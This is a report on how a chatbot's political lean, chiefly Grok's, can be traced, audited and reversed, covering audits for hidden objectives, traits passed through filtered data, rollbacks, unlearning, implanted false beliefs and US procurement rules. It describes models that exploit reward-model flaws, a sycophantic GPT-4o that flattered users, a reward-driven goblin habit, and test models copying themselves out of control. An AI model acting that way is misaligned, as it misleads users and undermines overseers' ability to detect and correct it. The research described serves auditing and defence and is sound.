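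Other methods examine the model's internals. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one that compares the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, averaging the difference over the first few tokens of unrelated text. An AI agent studies this difference, along with text the model writes when researchers amplify it, and describes what the fine-tuning was for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a single subject leaves a clear trace, which is the main reason for optimism about such methods. Their main limit is that training for a new version of Grok covers coding, mathematics and manners as well as politics, so a political signal would be one of many.

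Researchers can also easily mistake a difference in subject matter for an effect of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a remedy using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features, some of which people can interpret. Researchers adapt the tool in stages, changing the data and the model separately before combining them. They attribute a feature's change to the data if it appears when the old model processes the new data, and to the training if it appears when the new model processes the old data.

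Outsiders can't do any of this for recent versions of Grok, because they don't have the old weights or the new ones. They could do it for R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek's model, because both companies published their weights.

### Blind audits for a planted objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden aim without being told what to look for. The researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three with access to its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model through an API and did not find it.

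An outside tester of Grok is in the same position as the team that failed. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and the teams that succeeded knew there was something to find, which an auditor of a commercial model would not. A successful audit might establish that training rewarded Grok for distrusting newspapers, but only documents such as xAI's guide for tutors, or the messages in which staff discussed it, could show who decided that it should.

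### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these methods become less reliable if the training examples that caused the change look harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported such a case in *Subliminal Learning* in 2025, and Nature published the full study the following year as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed anything that was not a number. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same original model, the "student", on the sequences, and it began to name the owl as its favourite animal. Hostile behaviour could spread in the same way.

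van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with politicians. After training on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher that was supposed to love Donald Trump, Alibaba's Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers. The control, which had trained on an ordinary model's numbers, did so in about 0.06%. Qwen also became less reluctant to discuss politicians at all. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals.

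Reading the data would not have helped. For one of the animal preferences, a classifier trained to tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Testing the student for the teacher's trait can also fail, because the student may pick up a different trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found this among 30 favourite colours, where the transfers formed clusters.

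The effect has narrow limits. In the experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, a Mistral model showed almost no effect, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappears when training adjusts all the weights rather than only the small added set that LoRA uses. They also found that it depends on the system prompt. In one test, a student model named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. These results come from small open models. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so nobody can say whether the original results with GPT-4.1 have the same explanation.

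The most important limit for Grok is that the teacher and the student have to start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because the trait shifts the teacher's activations in a direction partly specific to that model, so the traces it leaves in the numbers have little effect on a different one.

This bears on Musk's admission in a California court on 30 April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk first replied that AI companies generally do so. When Savitt took that as a yes, Musk said "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*, and added that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI". An awkward statement under oath is better evidence than a post on X, but Musk did not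 say which versions of Grok were involved, how much text xAI used or what it was about.

xAI pretrains its own foundation models, so a hidden signal from OpenAI's models is an unlikely source of Grok's politics. Ordinary imitation is much more plausible. If ChatGPT's answers on immigration leaned left and Grok trained on them, Grok would have learned the lean from the visible text of those answers, much as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin has suggested. xAI could test this by removing the answers from the post-training data and training again. If the lean remained, the company would have to look for other sources, including its own corpus.

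Hidden signals are a more realistic concern when one version of Grok trains on text from another. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5, and its training included an AI-generated dataset. If Grok 4.5 generated that dataset, then Grok 4.6 started from the same weights as the model that produced its training data. A political lean in Grok 4.5 could then have passed to Grok 4.6 even through pages of mathematics, if the company's training method allows the effect at all. This would have happened without any engineer intending it, and reading the pages would not reveal it.

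### What an announcement proves

An owner's announcement is evidence of what the owner wants. Musk's posts of June 2025 show that he wanted Grok to rely less on the press, and they make it much more likely that the July prompt edit served his wishes rather than being an employee's private project. But we can't identify the cause of a change from the posts alone, because they are consistent with a new training corpus, a round of fine-tuning or one extra sentence in the prompt.

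Vague announcements are especially weak evidence. On 4 July Musk wrote that users should notice a difference, but the earliest known prompt edit from that weekend was in force by 6 July. Either xAI had already changed something else or he spoke too early, and almost any new behaviour would have seemed to confirm his claim. Musk was more specific when he promised to fix Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation by morning. Because he named both the answer and the deadline, the new answer is good evidence that someone acted on his wish.

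Denials have the same limits. xAI said that following Musk's opinions was not its "desired policy", which may well be true, but Grok 4 still looked up his opinions. Companies also have a reason to present welcome changes as planned and embarrassing ones as accidental. In both cases, an investigator should therefore ask for the version that was running, the text it received, and a test showing that the behaviour stops when the supposed cause is removed.

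## Reversing a change

A company can undo a change in a chatbot's behavior without knowing what caused it, as long as it has kept the earlier version. In July 2025, xAI deleted the line on political incorrectness from Grok's prompt on the day of the extremist posts, days before it published an explanation. Engineers can restore old weights in much the same way, by loading a saved checkpoint. Going back to an old prompt has almost no drawbacks, but an old model may lack abilities that people have come to depend on.

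### Five ways back

| Way back | Time | Who can do it | Loss | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the old prompt | Minutes to hours | The owner | Any useful edits made since | The weights, which never changed |
| Add a correcting prompt | Hours | The owner; API customers for their own products | Little, unless the new wording causes other faults | The tendency in the weights |
| Restore an old checkpoint | About a day for GPT-4o | The owner; anyone who holds a copy | Everything else the newer model learned | Faults the older model already had |
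| Fine-tune again | Days or weeks | The owner; anyone with downloaded weights | Sometimes unrelated abilities | Traces of the first change |
| Pretrain again | Weeks or months, then new post-training | The owner | The cost of the first run | Any lean in the new corpus or in reused post-training data |

Restoring a prompt or a checkpoint brings back a version whose behaviour the company has already seen. The other three methods produce a new combination that someone has to test. In July 2025, Musk gave up on using a prompt to correct Grok.

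### The GPT-4o rollback

An OpenAI update is the best counterexample to the claim that weight changes are harder to reverse. The company began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

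According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had seen enough complaints and usage data by Sunday 27 April to act. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable, so the old weights were back about five days after the rollout began.

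OpenAI explained the cause on 2 May, after the rollback. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

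Before the launch, some expert testers warned that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even if other measurements looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time.

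So an owner can reverse a weight change almost as quickly as a prompt edit, but the conditions for OpenAI's rollback were unusually good. The update was days old, users noticed the fault at once, the previous version was still a good product, and OpenAI wanted to go back to it. An owner who has deliberately changed a model's politics doesn't want to reverse the change, and nobody outside the company can load the old checkpoint.

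### When rollback fails

When OpenAI withdrew the update, it also lost the update's other improvements. A rollback loses much more when the political change is part of a major release. To restore Grok 4's political answers this way, xAI would have to give up the coding and engineering training that went into Grok 4.5 and its successors. It would more likely keep the new model and try to correct it.

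Delay has a similar effect, as OpenAI found with a more trivial fault. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this did not look alarming, and the company found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when mentions of such creatures had become even more common. The reward signal used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers.

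The habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. Model-written answers that mentioned creatures then entered the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone understood the problem. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 still had the habit. The company added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the habit, and published a command that deletes the instruction.

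A political lean could build up in the same way, and it would be harder to notice because a slightly one-sided answer contains no particular word to count. By the time someone had traced the lean, several generations of models might share it, and the last checkpoint without it could be a year old.

That checkpoint may no longer be available to customers. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* lists Grok 3 and an early version of Grok 4 among eight models that the company withdrew from its API that day. Requests under either name still work, but they go to Grok 4.3. A researcher who sent the same political questions to "grok-3" before and after that date could mistake the change of model for retraining. The notice does not mention whether xAI keeps the old weights.

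In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It describes this as a low-cost step. Running old models for the public is more expensive, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer. Anthropic has withdrawn most of its models about a year after release. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but made an exception and kept the model available. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models.

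A company that has kept the file of an old model can go back to it, but customers can't use that model until the company puts it back into service. Resellers follow the developers' timetables for withdrawing models. For example, Databricks, a data company that offers other firms' models, will stop selling GPT-5 by the token on 11 December 2026.

Rollback is least useful when the fault lies in the corpus, because every checkpoint trained on that text contains it. The company then needs a model from before the rewriting, or a new one. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for each of their models, which had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The work grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. For a model with the 1.5 trillion weights of xAI's V9 and the 15-trillion-token corpus assumed earlier, this gives

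20,000 × (1,500 / 6.9) × (15 / 0.55) ≈ 119 million chip-hours

or about seven weeks on 100,000 such chips. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would shorten the run, and newer chips are faster.

An owner who added political documents only in the last tenth of pretraining could return to a checkpoint saved just before that point and repeat the last tenth without them, using about a tenth of the compute of a full pretraining run. This is a good reason to save checkpoints during pretraining as well as after it.

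### Why models drift back

When rollback costs too much, the obvious alternative is to fine-tune the model in the other direction. This often works quickly, partly because fine-tuning does not hold as firmly as pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call the effect elasticity and compare a model to springs joined end to end. When further training disturbs the model, their theory predicts that, for each dataset it has learned from,

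size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same value

If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times as large as the post-training data, the model's fit to the post-training data should loosen 1,000 times as much as its fit to the corpus. This estimate treats training as a form of data compression and relies on simplifying assumptions, so the factor is at best a rough guide.

The experimental results go in the predicted direction. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but got worse faster during the second round of training, until they levelled off. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the second round taught the opposite behaviour, so the experiments do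 not show that a model drifts back by itself.

Harmless training can also reverse a change. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) describes a test on two versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Other researchers had trained both to accept impermanence, which made them less likely to harm people or copy themselves out of a company's control in test scenarios. One version had only been fine-tuned, while the other had first been trained on synthetic documents about the same philosophy, a stage called midtraining. Both were then trained on ordinary questions with answers in the model's own style. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the improvement and the version with it had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

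A corrected model can appear to relapse when later training would have shifted an uncorrected model in the same direction. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes models trained to stop following cues in their prompts. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the versions based on Google's Gemma had lost between 19% and 45% of the improvement. But the original model, which had never had the corrective training, also followed cues more often after the same fine-tuning. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the remaining loss was too small to distinguish from chance. A company that sees a political lean return after an update should therefore put an uncorrected copy through the same update before concluding that the correction wore off.

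Elasticity is an obstacle for Musk as well as for his critics. Ceron and colleagues found that the pretrained version of OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction as the finished chatbot. If Grok's corpus resembles the public ones, fine-tuning it to lean right would go against what it learned in pretraining, and each later round of training on coding or engineering could undo some of the shift. Musk would have to repeat the political training with every release or put the material into pretraining, where its effect lasts longer. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that the examples most at odds with a model's current answers do the most to pull it back toward its pretrained behavior, so a developer could also screen them out of later training.

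A model's behaviour can also revert while the change that altered it remains in the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's weights directly to steer its behaviour, then fine-tuned it. The old behaviour returned in some cases, but no run undid more than 2% of the edit. Fine-tuning had mostly added changes that counteracted the edit. A test of the model's answers alone would have counted these cases as successful reversals, even though the original weights had not been restored.

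### Unlearning and its failures

Removing a particular piece of knowledge, which researchers call unlearning, is harder than changing a habit. They usually attempt it by training a model to give the unwanted answers less often while keeping its other answers the same. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared facts that models had learned in pretraining with facts added by fine-tuning. It tested models that read both images and text, using questions about real and invented people and landmarks. Recall of the fine-tuned facts dropped sharply within the first pass through the unlearning data, while recall of the pretrained facts declined much more slowly.

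The paper also gives a mathematical reason why pretrained knowledge is harder to remove than fine-tuned knowledge. A developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge without damaging older knowledge by going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. No such weights exist for pretrained knowledge. Under the paper's assumptions, removing enough of it always damages other knowledge, and the minimum damage grows roughly with the square of the amount removed.

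In practice, the damage depends heavily on the method. The simplest one lowered one model's accuracy by 10 percentage points on the targeted subjects and by 11 on subjects the model was supposed to retain. The most successful method on a newer Qwen model cut accuracy on pictures of the targeted subjects from 89% to 3% and lowered accuracy elsewhere by less than 3 points. But that model still answered 41% of text-only questions about the targeted subjects correctly. A company that removed a political claim from a model in one wording could easily leave it intact in another.

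Knowledge that a model seems to have lost may return later. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reports that a model trained to forget a set of news articles scored 40.2 on a test of their content. Ordinary instruction training, given mainly to repair the model's general abilities, then raised the score to 58.1. The new data was unlikely to contain the articles, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. The model's ability to reproduce the articles word for word hardly recovered.

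*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds the same kind of return after fine-tuning on separate, harmless text, and identifies similar sentence structure as a hidden cause. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which a little loosely related text could "jog" a model's memory. That work took this as a sign that unlearning suppresses answers without erasing the knowledge behind them. In the small models of *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), unrelated training tended to move the weights back along the path the erasure had taken. In the steering experiment, by contrast, the edit survived, so there is probably no single mechanism.

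Not every deletion fails. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested invented birthdays that a model had learned by fine-tuning. After unlearning with two of the three methods, attempts to recover the birthdays succeeded less than 35% of the time. A developer who has trained a false claim into a chatbot therefore has the best chance of removing it if the chatbot learned it in fine-tuning and the old checkpoint still exists. If the claim came from the corpus, the developer should test for it again after every later update, including updates unrelated to politics.

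### What an implanted belief withstands

Customers and users cannot retrain Grok, but they can argue with it. Whether arguing corrects a false belief depends on where the belief came from. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

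The researchers then told the model in the system prompt, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to reason from first principles, but this lowered its belief only slightly. The model also still believed most of the claims after a four-turn debate in which Claude pointed out contradictions, and in a separate test with a Qwen model, longer reasoning had almost no effect. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic science, such as a different law of gravity. Under the same pressure, the model often abandoned beliefs that came only from a prompt.

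Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make prompted beliefs as firm as trained ones. They fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in a marked part of the prompt. When they put a new false fact in that part, the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt in 86% of simple tests, versus 9% for the original model. When a user said that authoritative sources disagreed, the model still abandoned the false fact more often than a model trained on that fact did.

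A claim such as "the left has caused more deaths since 2016" is more like the cake recipe than the law of gravity, because basic science doesn't contradict it. If Grok had learned the claim in training, an instruction to rely on "independent analysis", like the one xAI added in July 2025, would probably not remove it, because the analysis would start from the false belief. Giving the model the actual death counts might work better, but the system prompt in Slocum and colleagues' test did not include the correct facts. Neither study covered opinions about right and wrong, so a trained position on immigration may be more or less firm than a trained belief about cakes.

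These findings are consistent with elasticity. Further training changes the model's weights and can weaken an implanted belief even if nobody intends it, whereas a conversation leaves both the weights and the belief unchanged.

### Copies beyond the owner's reach

A company can roll back a model only on servers it controls. Anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can keep using them. After the GPT-4o incident, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." Users can also keep a downloaded model to avoid a change they dislike. Anyone with a copy of DeepSeek's original R1 could still use it after Perplexity released R1 1776, and a business running a downloaded model can refuse an update.

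A distilled model also keeps what it learned even if the original model is later corrected. If the OpenAI models from which xAI partly distilled Grok leaned left at the time, a later correction by OpenAI would not change Grok. Correcting Grok would likewise not change a chatbot that a smaller company had trained on Grok's answers this year. The company's customers might not know that the chatbot had any connection with Grok, and SpaceXAI would have no way to correct it.

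Restoring an older Grok would not remove Grokipedia's articles or Grok's public replies on X from existing collections of web text, which anyone can compile. OpenAI could search its own fine-tuning data for goblins, but not every other developer's. If a developer fine-tuned a model on Grok's text, and that model shared Grok's starting weights, it could pick up Grok's political lean through subliminal learning even after the developer filtered out the political passages.

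The ratings below assume that the person wants the change gone and that the owner has kept its old prompts and checkpoints.

| Change | Owner | Business customer on the API | Outside user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the system prompt | Easy: restore the old text | Easy: supply another prompt, though hidden text may remain | Very limited: reword the question or change chatbot |
| Change to retrieval | Easy: restore the old settings | Fairly easy: switch search off and supply documents | Limited: paste in other sources |
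| Recent fine-tuning | Easy: restore the checkpoint in about a day | Fairly easy while the older version is on sale, hard afterwards | Not possible without the owner |
| Fine-tuning found late or released with new abilities | Hard: retrain, and test for relapse after each update | Hard: a correcting prompt hides some of it | Not possible; arguing with the model rarely helps |
| Documents added late in pretraining | Hard: repeat the last part of pretraining and all post-training | Hard: change supplier | Not possible without the owner |
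| Rewritten corpus | Very hard: pretrain again, or return to a much older model | Hard: change supplier | Not possible without the owner |
| Any change to downloadable weights | Easy for its own service, impossible for copies | Easy: run the preferred version | Easy with suitable hardware and a copy of the old version |
| Lean passed on through distillation or published text | Impossible in other companies' models | Hard: the source may be unknown | Not possible |

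## Judging the owner's disclosure and authority

Only the owner of a closed chatbot can restore its old weights. Everyone else depends on what the owner discloses about a change and on any rules that limit what the owner may change. Musk told the public more than most developers do. Rumman Chowdhury told Axios that other companies were already discussing how to tune their chatbots' answers, and that "Elon is just dumb enough to say the quiet part out loud". Musk's posts still left out most of the information needed to check the result.

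### A checklist for announcements

A reader can ask seven questions about any announcement of a change to a chatbot's politics.

1. What was wrong? The owner should quote the answers that caused the complaint and say whether each was a factual error, a poor choice of sources or a lean on a question of value.
2. What should the model answer instead? The owner should publish the target that was set before training.
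3. Which part of the system changed? "Updated" can refer to the corpus, post-training, the system prompt or retrieval.
4. What did the company train on, and who chose it? A list of sources is incomplete without the people who picked the examples and wrote the rating rules.
5. How did the old and new versions answer the same questions? The owner should describe the questions and the grading, and give results for both versions.
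6. What else changed? Accuracy, refusals and behaviour on nonpolitical subjects can get worse while the political score improves.
7. Can people still use the old version? Testers need it to repeat the comparison, and customers need it if they want to refuse the change.

The owner gets two points for an answer that a stranger could check, one for a partial answer, and none for not answering, up to a maximum of 14. The score measures only disclosure, so an owner who published the data and tests for an openly socialist or conservative chatbot could get full marks.

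### Five announcements compared

Meta made a similar claim two months before Musk. When it released Llama 4, a family of models with downloadable weights, in April 2025, it wrote that all leading models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics", as quoted by 404 Media. According to Gizmodo, Meta blamed "the types of training data available on the internet" and likened the new model to Grok. It wanted Llama to present both sides of contested issues. As evidence of progress, Meta said refusals on such topics had fallen from 7% to below 2%, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025).

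Refusing fewer questions does not make a model more balanced. Suppose an old model refuses 7 of 100 questions and gives left-leaning answers to 50 of the other 93, or 54%. A new version refuses only two, and gives left-leaning answers to the five it no longer refuses. Then 55 of its 98 answers lean left, or 56%, so the new version answers more questions but is slightly more one-sided. The refusal rate also depends on which questions are asked, since Anthropic later measured a rate of 9% for a Llama 4 model on its own set of questions.

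Meta did not explain how it had corrected the data it blamed. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists about 40 trillion pretraining tokens for one Llama 4 model and 22 trillion for another. The text came from public and licensed sources and from Meta's own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts. None of this shows whether Meta removed left-leaning text, added other text or made the change in post-training. Experts told Axios that Meta seemed more interested in pleasing the political right than in neutrality. They may be correct, but a company can fix a real fault for a selfish reason, so the missing details matter more than the motive.

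The table shows scores for Meta's statement, Musk's posts of June and July 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's publications on political bias, and Perplexity's release of R1 1776.

| Question | Musk | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong? | 1: disputed answers, no correct figures | 1: a left lean, no examples | 2: five defined faults | 2: unequal help for opposing sides | 2: evasion on about 300 topics |
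| What should it answer? | 0 | 1: present both sides | 2: replies without the five faults | 2: equal depth, engagement and evidence | 2: full answers on those topics |
| Which part changed? | 1: names the corpus; xAI edited the prompt | 1: new model, stage not stated | 1: new models, stage not stated | 1: training and prompt, effect of each unknown | 2: post-training |
| What data, and who chose it? | 1: Grok and X users; no selectors | 0 | 0 | 1: describes character traits | 1: describes the method; experts unnamed |
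| Old and new results? | 0 | 1: refusals, questions not described | 2: older and newer models | 1: several models, no before and after | 2: original and retrained model |
| What else changed? | 0 | 0 | 1: refusals | 1: refusals | 1: mathematics and reasoning |
| Is the old version available? | 0: no promise | 2: downloadable | 0: no promise | 1: keeps weights, promises no general access | 2: downloadable |
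| Total out of 14 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 |

Another scorer could easily change any of these totals by two points, so the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is not meaningful. Both companies were reporting test results, not announcing a political retraining. They define bias carefully but disclose little about how training produced their scores. Perplexity had the easiest job because it was fixing a narrow fault in a model that anyone could download. None of the five names the people who chose the training material.

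Musk's low score would rise by a point or two if it included the system prompts that xAI publishes, but those prompts document the July edits, not the retraining he promised.

### Who may choose a chatbot's politics

People who defend an owner's right to choose a chatbot's politics point out that nobody can build one without making political choices. Every developer selects text, hires raters and writes rules, and some have overcorrected in the opposite direction from Musk. Axios recalls that Google's and Meta's image generators produced black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazis after apparent attempts to make up for a lack of diversity in the training images. On this view, a chatbot's owner may give it an outlook, as a newspaper's owner may, and people who dislike it can go elsewhere.

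Two people who spoke to Gold gave reasons to expect competition to work. Nick Frosst of Cohere, criticising Musk's plan, predicted that assistants with a known perspective would be less popular because people mostly want a task done, not "ideology repeated back to them". Dan Neely, who runs a company that protects celebrities from deepfakes, believed that people would eventually return to authoritative sources, but he called the journey there "very painful, very confusing" and said it arguably threatened democracy.

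The newspaper comparison fails when an owner announces a change openly but calls the result neutral. A reader who buys a conservative newspaper knows to allow for its slant, but someone who asks a "truth-seeking" chatbot about immigration has no such warning, even if the owner posted about the retraining months earlier. An open announcement protects users only if it gives the direction of the change, and the owner in this case denies that the change has a direction. Competition also protects users less when somebody else has picked the chatbot, as when an employer installs it or another X user tags Grok under a post.

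Some critics object to any one person having this much control over a chatbot. Lindsey Granger, a commentator, asks in The Hill's *Musk meddling with Grok AI over perceived woke bias* what happens to truth when a single billionaire "can pull the strings" of a chatbot with millions of users. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta's responsible AI team, told Gold that a long fight was beginning over whether the law should require AI systems to be factual or let their makers "tip the scales" towards their own politics.

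These critics think that announcing the change does not excuse it, and that calling it neutral makes it worse because users become less wary. Their case is strongest for a chatbot that people use as a reference work. It is weaker on what should replace the owner's judgement. If Musk stopped intervening, Grok's politics would still come from web text and from tutors and managers whom nobody elected. The objection also applies to good corrections. If Musk had only asked xAI to fix the misdated figures on political violence, the answer would have been more accurate, but one person would still have changed what millions might read.

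Chowdhury suggested treating powerful models more like utilities, since companies' incentives may differ from their users' interests. A regulator can set a fair price for electricity and test whether the supply is safe, but if it approved chatbots' answers on abortion, control over those answers would move from an owner to officials, whose politics change with elections.

Others would let owners choose but attach conditions, such as published rules, outside audits or public input. For systems that governments buy, Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, proposes independent evaluation of vendors' claims and public registers of the systems in use. Public input was tried in 2023, when Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result.

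This approach works best when an owner calls a political change neutral, because it makes that claim testable. The owner has to define "neutral", and an auditor then tests the old and new models against that definition. The main weakness is that an owner can pick a definition the model already satisfies. Auditors can reduce this problem by running several tests with different definitions and publishing all the results. They also need access to both versions, which American and European rules only partly provide.

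### American purchasing rules

No federal law requires chatbots offered to the American public to be politically neutral. The federal government instead uses its power as a customer. On 23 July 2025, about two weeks after Grok's extremist posts, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the language models that agencies buy. He wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

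Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out the order's two principles for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. "Truth-seeking" means that models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asked for those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to the user.

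That exception affects prompts and weights differently. A vendor can easily make an instruction to distrust the media accessible by publishing it. A lean that comes from thousands of ratings isn't written down anywhere, so the vendor would have to test for it and describe it. The word "intentionally" creates another gap because it leaves out a lean that nobody planned, and an owner who sincerely believes that a retraining removed bias will deny having encoded any.

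Vought's guidance of 11 December 2025 requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, help for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies that want more can ask about system prompts, the vendor's bias tests, pretraining and post-training that affect factual accuracy, and anything a reseller has added, including fine-tuning. Where practicable, they should avoid demanding the model's weights. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

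It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October 2026 and that its purchasing chief, John Tenaglia, called compliance with the White House directives mandatory. Each part of the department can adapt the templates' wording to the risk of a purchase, so two buyers of the same model may learn different things about it.

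The most specific terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the GSA's June 2026 draft listed ways to introduce ideological content, including the selection of training data and fine-tuning. The final clause, in force since 19 October, drops the ban on partisan judgments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective. The government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend the model at any time. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data.

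Two provisions are directly relevant to retraining. A contractor must notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the notice must give the purpose of the change, the method of evaluation and the harm found. Before replacing a model, the contractor must also make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor.

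The duty to notify would probably miss the most important case here, an owner who says that retraining made a chatbot neutral. By that account, retraining reduced the chatbot's bias, so the owner has nothing to report. Side-by-side access is far more useful. The test described earlier, with 41 questions, two models and two prompts, needs 3,280 answers, or about 110 a day for 30 days. Officials could run it if the vendor let them change the system prompt. With only the deployed prompt, they could still measure the shift but could not tell whether it came from the weights or the instructions. A contractor that resells another company's model has weaker duties, because it does not control when the developer withdraws the old version.

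The public gains little from this, since the notices and test results go to the government. Those documents may also cover a different product, because a vendor can give agencies a version with its own system prompt. A good result in a federal test therefore does not show how the public chatbot answers.

Enforcement has also been weak. Hickok wrote in March 2026 that a coalition including her own organisation had told OMB that Grok violated the order, citing its "white genocide" replies and its apparent doubts about the Holocaust death toll. The administration still kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. xAI's 18-month agreement of September 2025, at $0.42 per agency, predates the OMB guidance. Hickok also objected that OMB relied on vendors to test themselves. The GSA clause partly addresses this by letting the government run its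 own tests, but does not require it to.

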